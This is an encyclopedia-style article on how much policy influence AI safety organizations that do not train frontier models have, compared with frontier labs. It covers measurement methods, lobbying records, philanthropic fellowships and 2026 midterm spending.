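# Policy influence of AI safety organizations that do not build frontier models

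## The organizations, the policy arenas and how influence is measured

AI safety organizations study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or press governments to act on them. The dangers they name range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Some companies that build advanced AI also do safety research and lobby on safety rules, but most organizations in the field do not train large models. They publish research, test models others have built, brief legislators, draft bills and run public campaigns.

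A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. An outside organization is a nonprofit, academic group or independent institute that works on AI safety or its policy and trains no frontier models. Some people argue that not training them excludes outside organizations from the discussions where decisions are made, and so they lose most of their influence. An abstainer is an organization or person that could build frontier models, or work for a lab that does, but chooses not to. Few outside organizations are abstainers. A student network that could never have afforded a training run, for example, gives up nothing by not training a model. Its record shows how much influence an organization can have without building frontier models, but not how much a capable builder loses by abstaining.

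### The outside organizations

Advocacy groups try to change laws directly. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, while she was in high school. It began as a network of unpaid students and later turned to building coalitions. Revanur told Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that these coalitions include family-first conservatives, grieving mothers and Hollywood actors. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the San Francisco research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, works on national security threats from AI. Former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend started Americans for Responsible Innovation in late 2023 to press for rules on current harms and emerging risks. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, organized the 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause training the most powerful models for six months. ControlAI, which operates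 in the UK and the US, drafts bills and makes videos about the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than humans.

Policy research institutes supply analysis, and often staff, to governments. RAND has advised the US government since the 1940s on defense and many other subjects. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, studies how AI affects national security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began publishing in September 2023 and focuses on risks from frontier models.

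Technical evaluators measure what models can do. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. The timeline in *About Apollo* lists a pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and evaluations for all major labs in 2025.

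Academics take part as individuals. The most prominent is Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who won the Turing Award in computer science and chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the evidence.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, a state agency that tests advanced models, are products of policy and not outside organizations. Their existence is one of the outcomes to explain.

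These groups are outside the labs, but they are not representative of the public. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) linked most of that year's new Washington groups to effective altruism, a charity movement that had made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its priorities. She thought lawmakers would also need to hear from people outside the movement.

Some of these organizations also have ties to the labs. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but it relies on free use of the companies' models. It also receives funds from the UK AI Security Institute and holds a contract with the European AI Office, so two of the public bodies it might hope to persuade also pay it. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit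 company with a stated public mission. It had raised money from investors and was building tools that monitor AI agents. Apollo still trains no frontier model, but a law that required such monitoring would now bring it customers. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, had taken $20 million from Anthropic.

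### Four arenas

Outside organizations and labs both work in four policy arenas: legislation, summits, standards and public opinion. Legislation includes US state laws, federal bills and orders, and the European Union's AI Act. Summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and produce non-binding declarations and scientific reports. Standards include technical norms and frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies in which labs tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities found by testing. METR says it helped originate these frameworks by prototyping a way for developers to scale safeguards to measured capabilities. Many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. Public opinion produces no policy document, and it affects policy only when politicians fear or court voters.

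*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes four channels through which an actor can influence policy in these arenas. Groups lobby policymakers directly, campaign in public so that voters will press them, and try to affect who gets elected or appointed. Businesses also have structural power, because governments worry about where companies will invest and may adjust a policy without being asked. Any outside organization with staff and money can use the first three channels, but the fourth is almost entirely limited to firms. If it matters much in AI, frontier labs could have a good deal of influence without any observable lobbying.

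### Access, influence and direction

An actor has access when policymakers consult it, invite it, call it to testify or give it a place in drafting. Its influence is the difference between the policy outcome and what would have happened without it. Access is much easier to study because hearings have witness lists and consultations have published submissions, whereas the outcome without the actor can't be observed and has to be judged.

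European trade policy offers a case of access without influence. The European Commission had opened a dialogue with nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) working on development, human rights and the environment. In *Inclusion without Influence?*, Dür and de Bièvre (2007) surveyed NGOs and business groups and followed two negotiations, one on trade agreements with developing countries and one on access to medicines there. The NGOs gained access to policymakers but largely failed to change the outcomes, according to the project summary in *State-Society Relations in European Trade Policy*, from MZES, a social research centre in Mannheim. Dür and de Bièvre attributed this failure to the NGOs' lack of resources with which to help or hurt an official's chances of re-election or reappointment. That explanation applies only partly to AI, because some AI safety groups now spend money on elections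 and evaluators hold test results that officials cannot easily get elsewhere.

Agenda-setting means getting policymakers to consider a problem or an idea. It can be a form of influence even when no law follows at once, and anyone who studies only final votes will miss it. Dür gives the example of a directive that interest groups shaped before the Commission proposed it, and that then passed with hardly any lobbying. An observer might wrongly conclude that the groups were powerless.

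Organizations also differ in what they want from AI policy. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyzed 505 submissions to the European Commission's consultations in 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Every type of actor voiced concerns about AI and supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about the downsides and wanted laxer rules than NGOs, research institutes and other non-business groups. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The sample covered a far broader range of businesses than the handful of frontier labs, so the finding gives only a reasonable first guess about what a lab will want. Outside organizations also differ from one another. The CAIS Action Fund wants to maintain American leadership in AI, while ControlAI wants to stop the race to superintelligence.

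A group can even move policy away from its own goals. *A Glass Quite Empty*, an article on campaigners in world trade politics, finds that they had little or no influence on day-to-day trade policy, but that activism against any agreement at the World Trade Organization helped prevent a deal to limit farm subsidies.

### Three ways to measure influence

**Preference attainment** compares what an actor asked for with what the final policy contains. In one version that Dür describes, the researcher places positions on a scale and calculates

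influence = |ideal position − starting position| − |ideal position − final position|

Suppose a safety group wants a bill of strictness 10, the first draft is at 4 and the final law is at 6. The group's distance from the text has shrunk from 6 to 4, so it scores 2. This method can cover many actors and issues at once, needs only public documents, and reflects the effects of secret lobbying as readily as those of a public campaign.

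This measure typically errs by crediting a group for a coincidence. The group scores the same 2 if a scandal, a governor or a richer ally moved the bill and nobody read the group's letters. The measure can also miss real influence when two lobbies offset each other. If an industry campaign would have lowered the draft to 1 and the group held it at 4, the group scores zero even though it kept the draft three points stricter. *Structural lobbying power? (2026)* addressed a related gap. Earlier studies had rarely examined how often groups that lobby little or not at all get what they want anyway, so the paper studied such groups through a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic.

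Two further weaknesses matter for AI. First, it can be unclear what a group wants, because its public position may be a bargaining position. Tallberg and colleagues point out that businesses have called for more AI regulation and have also lobbied the EU to lighten the burden. Second, the method can understate the influence of groups with far-reaching demands. Dür discusses a variant, paired comparison, that ranks actors by how close their positions were to the final decision. Applied to the 1992 climate convention, it gave the United States substantially less influence than the EU or Japan. But influence is a matter of how far an actor shifted the result, and an actor with an extreme position can shift it a long way and still end up far from it. A campaign against superintelligence would be at the same disadvantage when compared with a group that asked only for transparency reports.

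**Process tracing** follows a decision through drafts, meetings and statements to find who caused which change. The researcher establishes what each group wanted, what it did, whom it met, how the decision-makers responded, and whether the group was satisfied with the result. When done well, it is the only one of the three methods that can rule out rival explanations one by one. It fails when important events, such as a decisive phone call, were not recorded, and a researcher who demands proof of every causal step may conclude that no group had any influence. Dür therefore expects process tracing to understate influence, and expects preference attainment to overstate it.

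Researchers also have to choose which decisions to trace, and they tend to choose the most public disputes. In AI policy, they write case studies of vetoed bills and last-minute amendments, but not of definitions that experts quietly supplied to committees.

**Attributed influence** is influence as judged by participants or observers, usually in a survey. It is cheap to measure, and respondents can consider every channel of influence, including those that leave no documents. But it records perceptions of influence, which can differ from actual influence. Lobbyists inflate their importance to impress members, or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-lobby. In European trade policy, NGOs and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. Expert observers have less reason to distort their answers, but they may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful, which could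 bias a study of whether frontier labs have more influence than everyone else.

The choice of method can reverse a finding about influence. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) measured the influence of 312 organizations active in Swiss energy policy by self-rating, reputation among peers and preference attainment, which is how much of what an organization asked for ended up in policy. Organizations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and their peers agreed. But larger budgets were associated with lower preference attainment, and this association was also statistically significant. Perhaps groups spend most when they are losing, or wealthy groups ask for more. Either way, a survey of Swiss insiders and a comparison of Swiss documents would have supported opposite conclusions about money, and there is no reason to expect influence on AI policy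 to be easier to measure.

Dür's remedy is to combine methods. One approach he describes combines a group's view of its own influence, the views of other key players, and the researcher's tracing of the process. He concedes that this doesn't settle what to do when the three sources disagree. For AI laws, the most useful combination is probably a dated request, a later draft that uses its wording, and a statement from someone with no reason to flatter the group that made the request.

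### Claims of credit

In 2025 Congress considered a clause in a budget bill that would have frozen state AI laws. The clause, which failed, was an attempt at preemption, the use of federal law to block or override state laws on the same subject. Encode says its co-executive director Sunny Gandhi "led successful efforts" against federal preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Success Stories* counts the clause's defeat among the group's wins. As evidence, it says the group helped to organize one coalition of over 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, and helped to gather more than 25,000 petition signatures.

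All of this activity may well have happened as described, but it does not establish who changed the outcome. *AI Regulation and Federalism*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, reports that the opponents also included 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general. Governors have their own access to senators of their party and their own reasons to guard state powers. Crediting Encode or Americans for Responsible Innovation with the result would require evidence that the clause would have survived without them, or that they recruited some of the officials who defeated it. Revanur told Qureshi, more modestly, that the resistance to preemption was a team effort to which Encode had contributed alongside allied organizations.

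Advocacy groups have a reason to overstate their influence, because they depend on donations and donors want results. Asking officials does not automatically correct for this, since they have an incentive to understate that influence. Few politicians like to admit that a lobbyist wrote their amendment. People also misremember, arranging unconnected events into a story in which their own work had an effect.

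ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* moves from claiming access to claiming influence within a sentence. The group counts more than 200 parliamentarians briefed and more than 110 UK lawmakers in its coalition, then states that it "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords and that its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The briefings are access, while the debates and hearings are agenda-setting if ControlAI brought them about. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the British claim some support, describing Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, as leading the push for that recognition through ControlAI. For Canada, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) names witnesses from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and others, which establishes who testified. Only the committee's members and staff could say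 whether it would have held hearings on AI anyway.

Some claims of credit are even harder to check. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Encode had cosponsored, and a weaker bill, SB 53, later became law. Revanur maintains that the first bill had to fail so that the second could succeed. By the preference attainment measure, SB 1047 counts as a loss. She may still be right, and her claim could be checked against the drafts of SB 53 and the recollections of those who negotiated it.

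## The argument that staying out forfeits influence

Encode worked on California's AI safety bills without ever training a model. According to the seat-at-the-table claim, a group like Encode gives up most of its influence, because policymakers listen to the companies that build frontier models.

The strongest form of the argument rests on the advantages of building frontier models and has little to do with lobbying budgets. A lab sees what a new model can do before anyone outside does. It will bear the cost of any new rule, so officials have more reason to believe it when it says the rule is needed. If it already follows a safety practice, lawmakers can cite its example when other companies call the practice impossible. Once one large developer backs a bill, the bill's opponents can't claim to speak for the whole industry. If everyone who worries about catastrophe refuses to build, the developers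 advising governments will be the ones who worry least about it.

### Who makes the claim

People seem to make this argument more often in conversation than in print. Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, asked on an online forum whether readers had heard it, because he wasn't sure it was common enough to write about. In his version, safety-minded frontier labs are good to have because regulators take major companies more seriously than small players or activists. Several people had heard the argument, one had made it, and another couldn't recall hearing it. One commenter called it a good argument that didn't quite fit Anthropic, which had not pushed for a coordinated pause in AI development. Another predicted that labs would use their private knowledge to dismiss everyone else in policy discussions and would end up regulating themselves. These few replies don't establish how widespread the belief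 is.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made a broader argument in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025. He argued that only a competitive frontier company can reduce AI risk in certain ways. It can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. A reputation for responsibility can help it recruit, which pushes rivals to compete on responsibility too. It can also tell the public how powerful models behave, and its practices can serve as prototypes for regulation. None of this requires regulators to give the company's opinions more weight than anyone else's, and Karnofsky thinks people can also do good safety work outside Anthropic.

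Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related but distinct argument about a "race to the top". He expects the rest of the industry to follow a lab that is both safe and commercially successful, because recruits, customers and regulators will reward it. This works mainly through imitation, so rivals might copy the lab even if it never spoke to a legislator.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a research case for working at the frontier. It argues that the most serious problems may appear only in near-human-level systems, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to know how both the problems and the methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the company expects that compelling evidence of the danger will come only from working with them. Anthropic would then "sound the alarm" so that the world's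 institutions could act. This is a plan to influence policy through evidence rather than through a builder's standing with regulators.

*Shutting down the Lightcone offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains internal messages about why the nonprofit Lightcone was closing a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. In one, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, described the idea critically. He worried that Anthropic's plan amounted to doing a lot of research that made models more capable, getting a seat at the table by the time AI became dangerous, and then being more careful than the others there. He did not think the plan was doomed, but he thought it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that without that trust the company was one more competitor in an arms race. A comment under the post instead describes a seat among AI developers, which would give Anthropic influence over the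 others. That influence could change industry norms without affecting any law.

### The premises

Anyone who advises a safety-minded group to build frontier models for the sake of policy influence is relying on four premises:

1. Building frontier models brings access to policymakers.
2. Access brings influence over what they decide.
3. A safety-minded builder uses that influence for safety.
4. Abstainers have no comparable route to influence.

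The idea that building frontier models brings access to policymakers has plenty of support. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, describes technology executives as regularly present on Capitol Hill and collects arguments over whether they should be. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in the article that governments often don't know what questions to ask about AI, and that companies have distinct knowledge of new capabilities, how well evaluations work and advances in training. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with a pro-AI super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on US elections). He warned that excluding industry would produce ignorant policy, though he also wanted academics and other technical experts involved.

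But these arguments for consulting the industry don't show that the industry needs another lab. If Anthropic had never existed, officials could have asked OpenAI or Google DeepMind how large models behave. A safety-minded newcomer might disclose bad news that its rivals would keep quiet, but otherwise it would add little to what officials can learn, and its main contribution would be to favor different rules.

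Access may also bring little influence, as it did for the campaigners in European trade policy. Karnofsky's interview with 80,000 Hours suggests one reason. He mostly declined to judge whether Anthropic should argue for stronger regulation, but he recalled that many people in AI safety were briefly excited about licensing AI. If Anthropic had supported it, he said, no licensing regime would have resulted, and the company would have lost credibility that it needed for later debates. Nobody can test this, but if he is right, a builder's influence depends on asking for what officials already consider reasonable. A builder could still improve the details of a bill, but it would have trouble pressing for the large changes that many safety advocates want. A campaigner without that credibility to protect can demand licensing and, even if the demand fails, perhaps make the next proposal look moderate.

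Karnofsky himself described a route to influence for people who don't build AI models. Open Philanthropy had funded animal welfare advocates who asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies often agreed quickly, sometimes after a small protest, whereas stakeholders would have fought over every line of a law. He put adherence to the pledges at around 50%, maybe more, and called this probably the most successful program Open Philanthropy had run. He also said that it worked only because the measures were cheap for the companies. Outsiders might get AI labs to adopt cheap safety measures in the same way, but a pause in development or a long delay before release would be expensive.

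Outsiders can supply evidence too, because a person can study a large model without having trained it. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. An evaluator with such access can give officials much of the evidence that a builder could, and has no product to sell. However, the lab chooses who gets access unless a law specifies it.

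### What theories of lobbying predict

Theories of business influence differ on how much building frontier models should add to an organization's policy influence. One theory emphasizes structural power, the influence companies have because governments fear losing their investment. It predicts that a US state will give in to labs more readily than Congress will, since a company can leave a state more easily than the country.

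However, structural power is poor support for the claim that staying out forfeits influence, because it mostly works against regulation. A lab can plausibly threaten to leave a state for passing a strict bill, but not for failing to pass one. A safety-minded lab that supports the bill therefore has to rely on persuasion, while rivals that oppose it can also threaten to leave.

Theories that treat lobbying as supplying information fit the claim better. Legislators lack time and expertise, so they listen to people who can provide what they lack. These theories predict that labs will have the most influence on technical questions that officials can't check, such as how much computing power should bring a model under a law. That advantage should shrink as governments hire their own testers.

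The same theories predict that officials will discount advice from anyone whose interests differ from theirs. A lab should then be most persuasive when it argues against its own interest, for example by supporting a costly rule or reporting that its model is dangerous. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as proof of risk while arguing for new policy. Even this warning was not purely against Anthropic's interest, because describing a model as dangerously capable also advertises it.

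Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, argues that business does best in what he calls quiet politics, when voters pay little attention and politicians defer to company expertise. When an issue becomes public and contested, politicians have more to fear from voters, and business loses more often. If this holds for AI, labs will do well in standards committees and in drafting definitions, and less well on bills that make the news. Outside organizations would then have a reason to seek publicity. But publicity helps whichever side voters favor, which may not be the safety side. A safety-minded lab would also lose some of its insider advantage, as its rivals would.

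Peter Haas, who studied international environmental cooperation, has a theory in which influence requires no investment. He uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognized experts who agree on what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. Uncertain governments turn to these experts, who can then define the problem and the range of solutions. For AI, Haas's theory predicts that academics and evaluators will have influence on questions where they agree and much less where they are divided, as they are on the probability of human extinction.

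Scientists at labs can belong to an epistemic community too, so Haas's theory supports the value of expertise, whether or not the expert works at a lab. One way to test the theory against the seat-at-the-table claim is to look at what happens when a well-known researcher leaves a lab. If influence depends on belonging to a company that builds frontier models, the researcher should lose it almost at once, but if it depends on expertise, it should last about as long as the researcher's knowledge stays current.

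### How commercial incentives bend a lab's advocacy

The remaining premise is that a safety-minded builder will use its influence for safety. The main objection is that labs depend on investors and cloud companies that expect a return on the billions of dollars spent on training. These backers will prefer a rival if a lab seems likely to shelve a finished model out of caution. So even founders who care little about wealth have to keep revenue growing, or they will lose the chips and researchers that keep them at the frontier. The seat-at-the-table claim implies that they would then lose their influence as well.

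In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days, after Microsoft, a major investor, had offered to hire him and his colleagues. The episode showed how much leverage investors can have. The dispute was over control of the company rather than regulation, but a lab's policy staff ultimately answer to the same management and depend on the same investors.

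Customers want reliable models, so a lab can profit from much of its technical safety research. But its interests diverge from the public's when someone else can delay a launch or impose a fine. The lab then has reason to prefer a weaker rule, a later start date, or a rule that matches what it already does. It might support a law that turns its own frontier safety framework into a legal duty while opposing licensing or broad liability. Such a law can still improve safety if it binds less careful rivals, but it also means that lawmakers start from measures the companies could accept.

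A policy employee who owns shares, likes their colleagues and hopes to keep some influence within the company may, without being dishonest, drop an unwelcome proposal before anyone objects to it. Outside organizations too face pressure from their donors, and sometimes the donor is a lab, as when Anthropic gave money to Public First Action.

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* as he left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He acknowledged the argument that AI companies have strong incentives to resist restraint, but replied that labs are also well placed to make restraint more likely by modeling good practice in evaluating danger, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting appropriate regulation. He didn't know the details of Anthropic's advocacy, but he thought it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than the company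 did.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and his interviewer put the family's stake in the company at tens, conceivably hundreds, of millions of dollars. He called concern about the stake "totally legitimate". He said he didn't care about money but didn't expect listeners to take his word for it.

Carlsmith's reply shows that labs can support restraint, but not how often they do when it is expensive. Jeff Hauser, founder of the Revolving Door Project, offered a rule that doesn't depend on how often they do. He told Chalfant that the government should collect as much information as it can from AI companies, but should regulate them rather than let them write the regulations.

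### A worked example

A builder could have more influence than an abstainer and still do less for safety. Suppose an actor changes a share *r* of a policy's provisions. Let *d* be the actor's net direction, meaning the share of those changes that favor safety minus the share that harm it. The actor's net effect on safety is then

net effect = *r* × *d*

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the point and are not estimates.

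| Actor | Provisions moved (*r*) | Moves toward safety | Moves away from safety | Net direction (*d*) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 20% | 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Abstainer | 8% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Suppose an organization that builds frontier models changes 20 provisions of a bill: it strengthens 12, weakens 6 and changes 2 in ways that don't affect safety. An organization that doesn't build them strengthens 8. The builder has two and a half times as much influence on the bill, but its net gain for safety is 6 provisions, compared with 8 for the other organization.

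A more consistent builder could have a larger net effect than the abstainer. The builder's net effect is 0.20 × *d*, where *d* is its net direction, and this exceeds the abstainer's 0.08 once *d* is above 0.4. A builder that moved 70% of its provisions toward safety and 20% away would have a net direction of 0.5 and a net effect of 0.10. The original builder would also have a larger net effect than an abstainer that moved fewer than 6 provisions in 100.

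The example weights all provisions equally. If the 6 provisions the builder weakens matter twice as much as the others, the builder's net gain is 12 − 12 = 0. The example also favors the abstainer, because it leaves out the possibility that an outside group's campaigns backfire or that the group is wrong about what makes AI safer.

The argument also leaves out the effects of building the models. Habryka worries that building them adds a competitor to the race, which would count against the builder even if its advocacy were faultless. Karnofsky thinks this harm is small. He expects that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and carry on. He also expects that AI progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies.

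### The selection problem

A would-be developer needs to know how much influence it would have if it built models and how much the same people would have if they declined. Comparing existing labs with existing nonprofits does not isolate the effect of building, because the two groups differ in many other ways, including their money, contacts, technical reputation and political goals.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab's influence is 10 and a typical nonprofit's is 3. If the lab's founders had set up a research institute instead, their fame and connections might have given them an influence of 7. They would have lost only 3 by staying out, so the gap of 7 between the lab and the nonprofit overstates their loss. The gap would understate their loss if they had no talent for running an institute and would have had an influence of 1, because they would then have lost 9.

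Comparing successful labs with nonprofits also leaves out the companies that tried to reach the frontier and failed. Karnofsky said that a few years earlier he hadn't been sure a company could compete and still put safety first. He had thought Anthropic might end up either irrelevant or just like its rivals. If the builder in the worked example had a 50% chance of reaching the frontier, and no influence if it failed, its expected net effect would fall from 0.06 to 0.03.

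How much a person gains by staying out also varies. Karnofsky thinks neutrality is much of what nonprofits have to offer. Because of his marriage, nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked, so he would have gained less than most people by staying outside. A professor with no financial ties to a lab would lose more neutrality by joining one.

Selection also affects who criticizes the labs. Akash argues in *Akash's Shortform* that many people entering AI safety hope to work for a lab one day and believe that a reputation for criticizing labs would rule it out. As a result, the strongest criticism comes from people who have already given up on such a job. If a study found that these critics had little influence, that might be because they are outside the labs, but it might equally be because they ask for more.

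Better evidence would come from tracking the same researchers as they move into or out of labs, for example by comparing their influence before and after they leave. Even then, researchers who resign in protest attract more attention than those who leave quietly, so their influence may be a poor guide to that of someone who never joined.

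## Lobbying, staffing and campaign spending

Public records, unlike theories of lobbying, partly show how large the labs' advantage in money and staff is. Federal lobbyists have to report their clients and spending every quarter, and super PACs have to name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Neither set of records covers grants to think tanks or salaries for congressional fellows, and donors worried about AI risk have spent heavily on both.

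### Registered lobbying

In 2025, 3,570 federal lobbyists, or 26% of the total, reported working on AI at least once, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted them for *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, by searching House disclosure records for any mention of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers.

Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest.

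The 82% figure is weak evidence about frontier labs in particular. The 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists include Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of tax work counts as much as one who worked only on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady also argue that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but the number of lobbyists can't establish that without evidence of what they asked for and whether Congress would otherwise have acted.

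Spending reports allow a closer comparison. In its first-quarter filing, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on federal lobbying. The table adds figures that journalists and the watchdog Issue One took from the other filings.

| Federal lobbying in 2026, $ million | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 3.75 |

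OpenAI's first-quarter figure comes from WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, the second-quarter figures from Quartz (2026), and the third-quarter figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The combined third-quarter total is uncertain. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put it at about $7.5 million for the two labs and the chipmaker Nvidia, but the company figures in Infobae add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method, which would not affect the labs' own figures.

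Both labs spend modestly compared with the largest technology companies. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), more than Anthropic spent in nine months. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google were the biggest spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

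Some outside organizations may lobby on a scale not far below OpenAI's. Legis1, a congressional news service, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $2.81 million on lobbying, but it's unclear over what period. If that was one year, the group spent at more than half OpenAI's 2026 rate. If it covers the whole time since the group's founding in late 2023, the rate is much lower. The group has also hired an outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund has its own entry in the federal lobbying register.

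The forms also list lobbyists and the issues and bills they worked on. Anthropic named seven lobbyists in the first quarter, including Benjamin Merkel, formerly the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate. An advocacy group with an address in Dover, Delaware, also named seven in its second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), two of them former members of Congress. The issues they raised included "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". The group's report and Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) have at least four bills in common, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which deals with export controls. The forms don't require lobbyists to state which side they took.

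The Dover group reported lobbying only the House and Senate. Anthropic also lobbied the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. This suggests that a lab's advantage in access may be greater in the executive branch than in Congress, though two forms are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Philanthropic grants and fellows in government

Donors can also pay for the experts officials rely on. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky co-founded, now operates as Coefficient Giving and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy had given CSET $55 million ahead of the center's 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. It also gave RAND $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for research on AI and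 biosecurity.

CSET's two grants alone total about ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. The comparison is loose because the grants paid for years of research, not lobbying. Still, lobbying disclosures on their own badly understate the resources behind outside organizations.

Some of the money pays for staff inside government. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first class of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of such staff. By autumn 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were in place. The three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Others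 worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

A fellow can help draft a bill before any outside lobbyist sees it, which is better access than a meeting or an invitation to testify. Organizations can get this access without building frontier models.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy goals, let alone draft laws its backers might profit from. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on the company's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that people in this network would push for licensing of advanced AI, which she thought would entrench the leading companies. She and other critics also worried that talk of future catastrophe would distract from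 bias, misinformation and other present harms.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no policy agenda, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. He also said he hoped government would one day have enough experts of its own to make such programs unnecessary. Open Philanthropy denied that it or its funders were seeking profit, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. The Senate offices that commented said senators or senior aides made the decisions.

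The reply is less convincing about how fellows were selected than about profit. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed ideological diversity. A program that chooses people with certain concerns doesn't need to tell them what to write. The claim that the network served the labs' interests is also weakened by the labs' disagreement over licensing, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed.

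Politico's most specific example of advocacy is that of Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who wrote in April 2023 that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Congress has not enacted licensing, and Politico did not trace any provision of a law to a Horizon fellow.

### The 2026 midterms

Two networks with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, favors light federal rules in place of state laws. Public First supports stricter regulation and defends states' right to pass it. Former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded its nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Stewart is also one of the Dover group's lobbyists.

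After the vote, NDTV Profit reported that Public First had spent over $63 million, by its own count, and that 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress (59%) had won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) had won, with two races still undecided.

The win rates are a poor guide to what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. To estimate a group's effect, one would subtract the wins its candidates could have expected without its help:

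seats gained = seats won − sum of each candidate's chance of winning without the group

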